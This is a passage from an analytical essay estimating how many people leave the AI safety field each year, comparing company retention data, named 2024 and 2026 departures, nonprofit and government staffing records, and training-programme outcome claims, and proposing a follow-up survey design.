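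Errors in the ratio are a more likely cause. People usually announce a new job quickly, but someone who has left without another job may not update their profile for months. If Zeki's sources missed half of the departures from Anthropic, the true turnover was about 9%, close to SignalFire's figure. SignalFire's data have the same weakness because they also come from self-written profiles, but SignalFire had more time to see departures from earlier years.

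Chance also affects these percentages. SignalFire does not give its sample sizes, and Anthropic was still small when it hired the people in this sample. If there were 150 of them, the 95% interval for two-year retention would be 74% to 86%, or an annual loss of 7% to 14%. For planning, it is reasonable to assume that Anthropic loses between 4% and 11% of its staff each year and OpenAI between 13% and 18%.

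### Safety teams are too small to show up

All these figures describe whole companies or their technical staff in general. By Olson's count, safety staff are only about 3% of the employees at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. If a company lost 40% of its safety staff and 14% of its other staff each year, its overall turnover would be about 15%, so nobody could detect the safety team's losses from that figure.

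Safety researchers could plausibly stay longer than their colleagues because they believe in the work, or leave sooner because they disagree with the company. The company-wide data don't show which is true, so using Anthropic's 4.4% as the exit rate for its safety researchers would be a guess.

Turnover also overstates how many people leave the industry. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at most 40% left this group of four companies. If turnover was 24%, no more than 10% of DeepMind's technical staff would have left the group that year. Safety researchers can move to even more places without leaving their field.

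Zeki also followed a fixed group, the 29 people listed as authors on DeepMind's 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Thirteen have since left DeepMind, so 55% remain after about five years. This cohort retention rate has a clear denominator, but the group is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 73%. Analysts could do the same with the author lists of safety papers, after removing authors who worked elsewhere at the time.

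They would also need to check what the remaining authors were doing. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors in the preceding year, some of them to its commercial Gemini models. A safety researcher who made the same move would have left the field while staying at DeepMind.

### OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024

The best-known count of departures from a safety group comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. That would mean 14 had left, or 47%. Both numbers are approximate. The loss would be 36% if 18 of 28 people remained, and 56% if 14 of 32 did.

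The total of 14 is believable because Goldman names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In the published reply, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or give different ones.

Kokotajlo described a slow and steady exodus during 2024, so the departures took about eight months. With an average staff of 23 over that time, annual turnover would be 91%. The loss is better reported as 47% over eight months, because an annual rate implies that the departures would have continued at the same pace.

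This group clearly left at a higher rate than the company's staff as a whole. If OpenAI was losing 18.1% of its staff a year, as SignalFire's figure implies, about four of the 30 would have left in eight months at that rate. The actual number was 14, a difference too large to be chance. But these departures made the news because they were unusual, and newspapers would not have reported the loss of three people from a safety group of 30.

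The 14 departures are also a poor measure of exits from the field. Leike went to Anthropic, so he stayed in the field as long as his main work there was safety. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and whether he stayed depends on how much of its work is meant to reduce risk and how much to make AI more powerful. Some of the people who remained at OpenAI may also have left the field. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left, and Kokotajlo said that some of its members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Anyone who moved to other work would have left the field without being included in his count.

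### Classifying the departures of 2026

Several people left AI companies publicly in 2026. Their cases are useful practice in separating turnover from field exits.

| Person | What happened | Counts towards employer's turnover | Counts as a field exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Left a safety team at Anthropic in February, partly to write poetry | Yes | Probably |
| Lilian Weng | Left Thinking Machines Lab in July, reportedly for OpenAI | Yes | No, unless she was doing safety work at Thinking Machines |
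| Joe Benton | Left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August | Yes | No |
| Josh Engels | Left Google DeepMind for independent safety research | Yes | No, if the new work is paid |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic in September | Yes | No, because he worked on capabilities |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI dismissed them by early October | Yes, all three | Unknown until about April 2027 |

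Of the eight people who left an employer, only Sharma probably left the field. CNN (2026) described him as the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and Anthropic replied that he was not the company's head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards, but his rank doesn't affect the count. Axios, in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), reported that he was leaving partly to write poetry. He may also have had other plans, so before recording an exit from the field, an analyst should check whether he took up paid safety work within six months of leaving.

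Coxon worked on pretraining, so he was not in the safety workforce. He had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), so he counts toward the turnover of both companies.

He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. A comparison of Anthropic's staff lists from January 2026 and January 2027 would miss him because he would be on neither, so comparing yearly lists understates turnover.

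Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, two weeks after leaving, that he would soon join METR. He had no employer when he published it, so a staff count taken that day could have counted him as having left the field. His move to METR is a clear case of changing employers while staying in the field.

Engels is harder to classify. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) described both men as moving into independent AI safety research. Benton took a job at an independent organisation, but Engels could be doing the same, working on a grant, or working unpaid. He would leave the workforce only if he worked unpaid for more than six months.

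OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that he believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The reason doesn't affect the turnover count, since a dismissal counts just as a resignation does. Whether the three have left the field depends on what they do next.

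Weng worked at OpenAI before she co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and according to Axios she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve future ones. She would count as an arrival at OpenAI but not in AI safety, because the job as described is capabilities work.

The six-month grace period can also misclassify people leaving DeepMind. Nolan reported in 2025 that the company was enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while still paying their salaries. A safety researcher waiting out a twelve-month clause before starting a safety job at Anthropic would look like someone who had left the field. Analysts should treat this time like parental leave and start the grace period when the restriction ends.

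### Why a list of news stories can't give a rate

Dividing the number of reported departures by the size of the field gives a poor estimate of turnover. Some of the people reported to have left, such as Coxon, were never in the safety workforce, and most departures from safety jobs are never reported. Even 10% annual turnover in a field of about 1,100 people would mean about 110 people leaving an employer each year, many times the number in the table.

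The people journalists write about are also unusual, because they tend to work at famous companies and to have something to say about why they left. A researcher who quietly leaves a five-person nonprofit for a bank will not be in the news, and neither will one who moves from a safety team to a capabilities team at the same company.

This probably makes field exits look like a smaller share of departures than they are. People who resign in protest over safety usually care a lot about it, and many look for another way to work on it, as Benton did. People who have lost interest in the subject have less reason to announce that they are leaving. One probable exit among eight departures is therefore weak evidence that seven in eight leavers stay in the field, and the sample is also tiny.

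In measuring turnover, news reports are useful mainly for checking other sources, because they name people who have definitely left and give approximate dates. If a dataset built from LinkedIn profiles still listed Korbak, Wang and Balesni at OpenAI in January 2027, its other departure dates would probably be late too.

### Nonprofits and government institutes

American nonprofits don't have to publish their turnover, but their tax returns often contain enough to estimate it. Larger ones file a public return called Form 990, which includes the number of people they employed at any time during the calendar year. An archived staff page or an annual report may give the headcount at the end of the year. Then:

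Departures = people employed at any time in the year − people employed at the end of it

Suppose a safety nonprofit had 34 employees in January and 40 in December, and its tax return counted 48 people employed at any point in the year. Eight people therefore left, and dividing by the average headcount of 37 gives a turnover of 22%. If three of the eight were summer interns, turnover among regular staff was about 14%, so it helps to ask the organisation about short contracts.

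The staff count on the return leaves out contractors and usually staff employed abroad, so the analyst has to exclude them from the staff page count too. The method doesn't work for projects that operate under a larger charity, because the charity files one return for all of them. The return also doesn't show where departing staff went, so it can be used to estimate turnover but not exits from the field.

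Government institutes publish some staff numbers, but mostly for the departments they belong to. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament (*Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). That is a net gain of more than 86, but we can't tell from it how many of the original 14 have left.

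The same department reported about 100 joiners and 30 leavers in the financial year 2023/24, in another answer on Parallel Parliament. These numbers cover payroll staff across the whole department, which said it had not yet developed measures such as length of service. A further answer on the site gives a total of 148 leavers since the department's records began. Neither answer includes the average headcount needed to calculate a turnover rate.

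Applying the department's ratio of 3.3 arrivals per departure to the institute would be a mistake. The institute's technical staff grew about sevenfold in roughly two years, so the formula would give an annual turnover of 42%. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* gives a turnover of 6.9% for the civil service as a whole, a five-year low. The institute's real figure could be anywhere between the two. Its researchers can earn far more at an AI company than most civil servants could by leaving, which is a reason to expect turnover above 6.9%.

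The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government website. A department that counts transfers as departures would record the whole institute as leaving in a single year, even if no one left the institute. Excluding the institute's staff from both the departures and the headcount for that year would correct the departmental figures.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CyberScoop (2026) reported that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump took office in January 2025. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. If the laboratory hired nobody in that time, it lost about 24% of its staff.

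That rate does not apply to CAISI, which NIST (2026) lists as a separate unit from the laboratory. The CAISI departure that drew the most attention was that of its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July 2026 after three months. MeriTalk called it the second change of leadership there in three months. Directors of government bodies often change for political reasons, so this turnover is a poor guide to how long CAISI's model testers stay.

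Even a good figure for CAISI would need interpretation. NIST lists supporting the adoption of American AI among the centre's aims, along with its secure deployment, and staff who work mainly on adoption would not count under the work rule. The UK institute is an easier place to start, because a member of parliament could ask for its joiners, leavers and average headcount in each year, and the answer would give its turnover without the formula.

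## Making a provisional estimate from the existing sources

No available source counts the people who leave AI safety each year. The sources instead count related events, such as members no longer answering a survey or staff leaving an employer, over periods of one to nine years. Converting these counts to annual rates shows how much they differ, and knowing the likely errors in each helps in choosing a plausible range.

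### The sources on one scale

The table converts retention to an annual exit rate using the earlier formula. The last column gives the likely error in using each rate to estimate exits from AI safety. Several rows come from Todd's 2020 review, *More empirical data on value drift*.

| Source | Population | Event counted | Period | Annualised rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildeford | EA Survey respondents | Missing from a later survey | 4 years | 12% | Probably too high: people can stop answering and keep a safety job |
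| Giving What We Can | Pledgers who recorded donations at the start | No donation recorded | 5 years | 13% | Probably too high: stopping takes no change of job |
| Todd | 16 highly committed acquaintances of one member | Fell below that level | 5 years | 11% | Too high: includes cutting back |
| Todd | 22 less committed acquaintances | Fell below that level | 5 years | 18% | Too high for people in full-time jobs |
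| Todd | 69 people at a 2014 retreat | Left both the community and its kinds of work | 6 years | 2.6% | Too low: ignores changes of cause |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 129 employees of the movement's organisations | No sign of involvement | About 1 year | 4.7% | Too low: reading the forum counts as staying |
| Todd | 27 of 80,000 Hours' biggest successes | Left both the community and its kinds of work | 2 years | 0% (upper bound 5.4%) | Too low: chosen for their success |
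| MATS | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Not working in AI safety when counted | About 2 years (assumed) | 11% | Either way: includes people who never entered, but late entrants hide exits |
| SignalFire | Staff hired by Anthropic and by OpenAI | Left the employer | 2 years | 11% and 18% | Too high: some leavers stay in the field |
| Kwiek and Szymula | Scientists who first published in 2000 and in 2010 | Stopped publishing | 9 years | 6% and 9% | Unclear: a different profession |

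The MATS rate depends on a guess about how long ago the average alumnus finished. If that was three years ago, the rate falls to 7%. The table omits the 80% in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* because the profiles include people who were still doing their fellowships. It also omits OpenAI's loss of 47% of a safety group in eight months because that was a single, unusual episode.

Annualising assumes that people leave at a constant rate, which can produce impossible results. *Retention in EA* makes the same assumption when comparing the movement with other groups, and its comparison with religion implied a negative drop-out rate. It suggests this could be because people rejoin when they are older, or because earlier generations are more committed. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but the same problem could turn 12% into 8% without anyone noticing.

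The mean of the twelve rates is 9.7%, but it is a poor estimate because it depends on how the samples are divided into rows. Giving the retreat's speakers and staff their own rows would lower it to 8.4% without adding any information. The rows also measure different events. Among the 16 highly committed acquaintances, 11% a year fell below their original level but only 2.6% a year left altogether, so averaging them to 6.8% would not measure either event.

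It is better to use each source to judge which retention rates are plausible than to combine the sources in a weighted average. In the discussion of *EA Survey 2018 Series*, a reader asked how to weight three estimates of four-to-five-year retention, 74%, 60% and 16%, to get a single figure. Their plain average is 50%, ten points below the nearest estimate. The 16% comes from the unreliable email matching, so giving it any weight would make the combined figure less accurate.

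### Low, central and high rates

Reasonable annual rates of exit from the field are 5% (low), 10% (central) and 20% (high). No source has measured these rates, which are inferred from the table with a good deal of judgement.

The low rate, about 5% a year, would apply if new entrants left as rarely as the established staff of effective altruism organisations did in the Centre's check. The retreat and the 80,000 Hours successes gave lower rates, but both estimates are biased downwards, so a rate below 5% seems too optimistic. Many entrants do get stable jobs. MATS says more than 200 of its alumni who finished before 2025 work at organisations such as Anthropic, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

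The central rate is close to several estimates that have different flaws. Each year, 6% to 9% of scientists stopped publishing, and the MATS figure converts to 7% to 11% a year. Todd's five-year estimate of 40% for the least involved Giving What We Can members is equivalent to 9.7% a year. The central rate is also compatible with the company data. If OpenAI loses 18% of its staff a year and a little over half of them also leave the field, about 10% of its staff leave the field each year. But the company's safety staff may not behave like its other employees.

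The high rate assumes that new entrants leave the field about as fast as the less committed acquaintances, or as OpenAI's staff would if nearly everyone who left the company also left the field. The strongest evidence for this rate is that many newcomers have no permanent job. Of the 18 people MATS followed up after its 2024 extension, six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and only one was at a technical safety organisation. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* quotes one respondent who had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

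Some people already in the field also show signs of strain. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes someone who came to a summer residency expecting to make a major life change to join the field, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. It also cites a survey of about 80 people in AI safety and other high-impact causes, 45% of whom had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey doesn't give an exit rate. If a tenth of that 45% left within a year, the rate would be 4.5%, and if four in ten did, it would be 18%.

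The next table shows how many of 100 entrants would still be in the field at each of the three rates. In the falling version, each year's rate is nine-tenths of the previous year's, so the rate five years later is 59% of what it was. This fits Todd's guess that drop-out in years 5 to 10 is 50–75% of the rate in the first five years.

| Scenario | First-year rate | After 1 year | After 3 years, constant | After 3 years, falling | After 5 years, constant | After 5 years, falling |
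|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 95 | 86 | 87 | 77 | 81 |
| Central | 10% | 90 | 73 | 75 | 59 | 65 |
| High | 20% | 80 | 51 | 55 | 33 | 41 |

Neither version accounts for people who return, and including them would raise the later figures somewhat. Losses could also fall much more sharply after the first year. If 20% of entrants left in their first year and 7% of those remaining left in each later year, 60 of every 100 entrants would be in the field after five years, almost the same as in the central scenario with a constant rate. If a funder sees a fifth of a new cohort leave within a year, it does not follow that only a third will be left after five.

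### The nearest published assumption

There seems to be no published estimate or forecast of the rate at which people leave AI safety. The nearest is an assumption in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which describes models built in 2023 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The models value a student programme by adding up the research each participant is expected to do over 60 years, after multiplying each year's research by the probability that the person is still in the AI profession.

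The probability of staying in the AI profession is higher than the probability of staying in AI safety, because someone who moves from safety to capabilities work is still in the profession. The models include some departures from safety separately, as a share of students who shift to less relevant research after finishing a PhD. Deriving an exit rate from the models would require combining this shift with the probability of staying in the profession.

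In the models, the probability of staying follows an S-shaped curve, so few people leave at first and the rate of leaving then rises, whereas the rate in the table above falls. This is only weak evidence against a falling rate, because the post describes the models' assumptions as first-pass guesses. The models also treat research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. This discount reflects the view that early work has more influence on a growing field. It applies equally to people who never leave, so it is not an exit rate.

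### Checking the rates against growth

An exit rate also implies how many people must have entered the field. By McAleese's estimates, technical AI safety grew from 300 FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025. If it grew by the same percentage each year, it supplied about 1,300 person-years of work over that time (300 × 3 ÷ ln 2). The number of entrants is the net growth of 300 plus the number of exits:

| Exits per 100 person-years | Exits over three years | Entrants needed |
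|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 365 |
| 10 | 130 | 430 |
| 20 | 260 | 560 |

Training programmes could have supplied most or all of these entrants. MATS had 446 fellows in its first four years. If 80% of them went into technical safety, that would be 357 people, nearly as many as the low rate requires. The real number is smaller because some fellows work on governance and others were already in the field.

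Other fellowships add many more. Clay estimates in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that his 647 profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni of the nine programmes, which implies about 1,300 to 1,900 people. Leaving out the four programmes that focus on policy or journalism reduces this to roughly 870 to 1,300. If half of them had found technical safety jobs, that would be 435 to 650 people, enough for the central rate and possibly for the high one. Others enter through PhDs or directly from industry. The growth figures therefore don't rule out an exit rate of 20%.

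In principle, the calculation can be reversed to estimate the exit rate from the number of entrants:

Exit rate = (entrants − net growth) ÷ person-years

With these figures, every 130 additional entrants raise the exit rate by ten percentage points. If 800 people had entered technical safety, the rate would be 38%, far above any rate in the table of sources. But nobody knows the number of entrants to within 130, so the reversed formula is of little use for now.

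The programme figures also cast doubt on McAleese's estimate that the whole field has only 1,100 FTEs. If 80% of all 1,300 to 1,900 alumni worked in AI safety, they would number about 1,040 to 1,520, which would leave little or no room for anyone who had not done one of the nine fellowships. Either the field is larger than McAleese estimated, or the alumni whom Clay didn't find are less likely to have stayed, and probably both are true.

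Some of the measured growth also came from finding more organisations. The organisations on McAleese's 2025 list that existed in 2022 add up to about 400 technical FTEs, although this total uses their later sizes. If the field really had 400 technical FTEs in 2022, its net growth was 200 and people worked about 1,480 person-years in it over the period. An exit rate of 10% would then require about 350 entrants instead of 430. If 430 people did enter, the exit rate was 15.5%, so undercounting the workforce in the starting year can make retention look better than it was.

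### The assumption that matters most

Assuming a falling exit rate instead of a constant one changes the five-year result by four to eight people out of 100, while moving from the low rate to the high one changes it by more than 40. The estimate therefore depends most on how closely new entrants are assumed to resemble established staff, who left at about 5% a year.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 entrants leave at 5% a year, like those staff, and the other 40 leave at 20%. After five years, about 60 of the 100 would still be in the field, which is close to the central scenario. If the proportions were reversed, about 51 would remain. Moving ten more people from the slower-leaving group to the faster-leaving one lowers the result by four or five.

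The mix may be changing quickly. By one estimate, research fellowships will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number of FTEs McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Graduates who find no job lower the placement rate, but those who live on a series of short grants will enter the workforce and may leave it quickly. A funder who knows how many of her grantees have permanent jobs can replace the 60 and 40 with her own numbers, but she would still have to guess the two exit rates.

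## Why reliable figures are scarce

AI safety has no licence or register, so people can start or stop working in it without telling any official body. Medical regulators, by contrast, keep a register of everyone licensed to practise and can count the doctors who give up their licences. Anyone who wants to count exits from AI safety has to rely on records that governments, employers and training programmes keep for other purposes.

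### Official statistics can't isolate the field

Governments count workers by occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, every US federal agency that publishes occupational statistics must use the same set of codes. There is no code for AI safety. Many technical researchers would probably fall under "computer and information research scientists", and the operations manager of a safety nonprofit would be grouped with managers in every other industry.

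O*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* puts US employment in that occupation at 40,300 in 2024. Even if all 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's worldwide count were Americans in this occupation, they would be only 1.5% of it. If their exit rate then doubled from 10% to 20%, another 60 people would leave each year, or 0.15% of the occupation, which is too few to notice in figures for the whole occupation.

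A new code would take years. The government updates the codes about once a decade, and the first round of public comments on the next version closed in August 2024 (BLS, *2028 SOC Revision*). In that round, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the codes, invited proposals for new occupations and asked proposers to name any related professional associations or unions (OMB, 2024). AI safety has none that most of its workers belong to. If the field misses the 2028 version, it may have to wait until the late 2030s.

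Even a code for AI safety might not help much, because occupational codes describe the work people do, while AI safety is defined by what the work is for. "Green jobs" have the same problem. FAS's *Revitalizing Federal Jobs Data* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no separate category for them and has to assemble one from codes ranging from restaurants to construction. Budget cuts ended federal work on the green categories in 2013.

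*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes a Census Bureau programme that links workers to employers through their Social Security numbers and can track a person through unemployment into the next job. This is close to what a retention study needs, but the records give each worker's industry, not their occupation. They also tend to miss independent contractors, which would exclude many researchers living on grants. Some states have begun to collect job titles, but a title such as "research scientist" doesn't distinguish safety work from capabilities work.

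### Employers have little reason to publish

Employers know who left and when, and a team's manager often knows where they went. But publishing a high turnover rate would put off recruits and tell rivals where to look for staff. A low rate would be good publicity, but the employer would then have to publish the next year's rate too or explain why it had stopped. If only employers with low turnover publish, the average published rate will be too low. At the many safety organisations with five or fewer staff, a turnover rate would also reveal whether one or two particular people had left.

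A company can discuss its staffing risks in public without saying anything useful about its safety team. Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing flagged the company's dependence on key staff.

Former employees can supply some of the missing figures, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he estimated how many of OpenAI's safety researchers remained. But exit agreements can discourage them from talking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, and that it banned departing employees for life from criticising the company and even from acknowledging that the ban existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

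Piper thought this explained why no former employees were talking about a series of prominent resignations. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her and the reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign.

OpenAI changed its policy within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing most former employees from the ban and had told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also said it would drop the clause from its standard exit paperwork, according to Quartz. It did not release people whose clause was mutual, meaning each side had promised not to criticise the other.

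Terms like these interfere more with learning why people leave than with counting departures. Someone who has promised not to criticise OpenAI can still say where they work now, and their LinkedIn profile will often show it. But the promise may stop them from discussing how many colleagues left and why, and some will ignore any survey about a former employer to be safe. The 2024 change removed much of that pressure at OpenAI, though ordinary confidentiality duties remain. Less is publicly known about exit terms at other AI companies.

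### Programmes measure success early

Training programmes have names and starting dates for thousands of people and want to publish their results, but they mostly report whether alumni found jobs, because that is what they know when the next grant application is due. A three-month programme that has to apply for more money within a year can't yet know how many of its alumni will stay in the field for two years. Programmes also use their figures to persuade people. LASR Labs gives its 90% in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gives its 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

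In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 of the field's talent programmes publish about their results. The programmes included MATS, BlueDot, LASR Labs, Talos, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. The auditor had no stake in any of them. They used AI to search for the programmes' claims and extract the findings, then checked every figure against the live web page.

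| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 | Value for estimating retention |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 | Limited: it mainly shows who would have entered the field anyway |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 | High: it limits the possible error from people who did not answer |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 | None |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 | High: nobody can adjust the definition of success after seeing the results |
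| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 | Moderate: they can reveal who is missing from the count |

The auditor was most concerned about the lack of comparison groups. The programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could compare the people they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. None has published such a comparison. The auditor pointed out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. A comparison group would help show how much credit a programme deserves, but a retention rate can be accurate without one.

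For retention, the missing response rates are more serious. The lack of measures fixed in advance also matters, because a programme that decides after the survey whether unpaid research or a second fellowship counts as "working in AI safety" can get figures that differ by many percentage points from the same data.

The auditor checked each figure against the web page, which catches figures that the AI got wrong but not reports that it failed to find. The zeros are still probably right, since people from MATS and another programme replied in the comments and neither pointed to a comparison study that the auditor had missed. But the audit covers only what programmes publish, and some have unpublished information.

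The auditor also suggested that the programmes with the most money were the least rigorous. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one that commissioned an external assessment and published it in full, while BlueDot has raised $35 million and doesn't define the "impactful roles" in its 25% figure. The pattern is doubtful because MATS replied that it has the most money of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data, and the auditor had called it one of the most transparent. The camp's assessment was not fully independent. Holton and Yagudin disclose that the directors of their firm, Arb Research, are alumni of the camp. They say that the investigation itself was independent, but that the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication.

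### What the programmes said in reply

MATS gave another explanation for the camp's openness. It said the camp's fundraising had largely failed, and better-funded programmes had less reason to commission an outside review. That is plausible, and it supports the view that programmes publish evidence when they need to persuade someone. MATS also said that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never published the results. One commenter wished that the funder would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million.

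ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had already used in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply, the full cost of each outcome, and caveats. ML4Good had fixed its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts began, and it plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort. It could respond quickly because the assessment already existed. Other programmes may have similar documents that only their funders have seen.

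Ryan Kidd of MATS defended the programme's priorities, saying that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and that many of its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. MATS expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so it is reluctant to make any cohort worse for an experiment. Its mentors are volunteers who want to work with the best applicants, and they might leave if MATS chose fellows by lottery.

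This is a good argument against randomising admissions, which another commenter had proposed, but not against recording where alumni work. The auditor replied that a study of past applicants would not require any mentor to take a fellow they didn't want. If only the next few years matter, early exits also matter more, because the field loses two-thirds of the useful time of someone who leaves after one year of a possible three.

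### The case for waiting

Some programmes had good reason not to track their alumni from the start. The auditor acknowledged that most are small and fast-moving, with no spare staff and nobody trained in evaluation. A new course that has run only one cohort has little retention to measure, and its staff can reasonably put teaching first. That excuse weakens as a programme grows, and it is hard to accept from one that has trained hundreds of people or raised tens of millions of dollars.

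Small cohorts also make it hard to protect people's privacy. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time. If it reported that 13 of 14 alumni were still in AI safety, anyone who knew the group could probably work out who had left. LinkedIn may already show the departure, but it would not show a reason such as burnout or a dispute with a mentor. 80,000 Hours cited a similar concern for keeping its follow-up of large plan changes private.

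Consent is another problem, because fellowship applicants gave their details so that the programme could decide whether to accept them. The auditor advised programmes to get fresh consent before using those records to study careers, or to document a legal justification for not doing so. Both options take time that a small team may not have.

### Missing replies and short careers

Even a programme that tries hard to follow its alumni will lose touch with some of them, especially those who have left the field. In the 2025 MATS alumni survey, far fewer respondents came from earlier cohorts. Of the 106 whose latest cohort is known, 33 came from the eighth programme and its extension, 30 from the seventh, 23 from the sixth, and 10 each from the fifth and fourth.

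Older cohorts may have been smaller, which would explain some of this drop in responses, and alumni who stop replying may be busy rather than have left the field. But only the older cohorts can show whether people stay for several years, and they have the fewest survey responses.

Researchers also have few long careers to study, because the field has grown so fast. On McAleese's figures, only 36% of the 2025 workforce could have worked in the field for three years even if nobody had left. With an exit rate of 10% a year, the share would be about 27%. Survival methods can use the shorter records, but those records contain no information about departures in the fifth year.

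### What money would fix

The shortage of staff time would be fairly cheap to fix. Looking up MATS's first 446 fellows would take about 37 hours at five minutes each. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now. Offering the same to 2,000 people, including alumni, would cost at most $100,000, while the auditor put total spending on AI safety talent programmes at $70 million or more. The payments would probably persuade some busy people to reply, but fewer of those who had left unhappily.

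Employer records are harder to obtain. A nonprofit that depends on grants may share its records if a funder asks, but no plausible research grant would persuade Anthropic or OpenAI to publish figures that could hurt their recruitment. Funders also can't buy an occupational code that separates safety work from other AI research. The fourth MATS programme ran in summer 2023, so no amount of funding can produce five-year retention figures for its alumni before 2028.

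## How to collect better figures

A funder or research group that began enrolling people in January 2027 could publish a two-year retention rate for AI safety by the end of 2029. It would need to list people as they enter the field, ask them at fixed times what they are doing, look up those who don't answer, and publish the results with their uncertainty.

The US government has tracked scientists in a similar way since 1973. Every two years, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs the *Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR)*, which covers people with American research doctorates in science, engineering or health. In 2023 the sample was 125,262 people, representing about 1.2 million, and 65% answered. NCSES draws the sample from a file of everyone who has earned such a doctorate, and it keeps people in the sample even if they leave research.

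### Step one: list people when they enter

The list should combine three sources: admissions to training programmes, recipients of grants, and new hires at organisations that do AI safety work. A researcher hired straight from a physics department may appear only among the new hires. Whoever compiles the list has to merge duplicates and record whether each person entered through a permanent job, a short grant or a funded degree. After that, they should not add or remove anyone because of what that person did later.

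The list needs two dates for each fellow, one for admission and one for the start of their first job, grant or funded degree after the training. Retention is measured from the second date. Fellows who never reach the second date stay on the list. If half of those admitted reach it, 1,200 admissions would produce 600 entrants. Programmes are now large enough to supply that many. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs the research training programme SPAR, expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round.

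Programmes should ask for consent after they have made their admissions decisions, so that nobody thinks refusing could hurt their chances of admission. The consent should cover follow-up messages, searches of public profiles, matching against other lists, and publication of totals. Each person should give a personal email address, since work and university addresses often stop working when people leave. They should also name a friend or relative who will know how to reach them. NCSES collects such contacts too, and its staff call or email them when they can't find someone, according to its *SF-83-1 Supporting Statement (Part B) for the 2023 Survey of Doctorate Recipients*.

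Kairos is testing a shared database called Talent Commons, which could make this step easier. It holds information about programme participants and job applicants, who can see their profiles, add to them or opt out at any time. Its main purpose is to help employers and programmes find candidates, though Kairos hopes it will also help to track the impact of programmes. People who have left the field have good reason to opt out of a recruitment database, so a retention study could use it to find entrants but should then keep its own list, with separate consent from the people on it.

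### Step two: send a short form at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months

The first form goes out after six months because some people leave that quickly. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that programmes can count someone as a success who is gone six months later. The form could have six questions:

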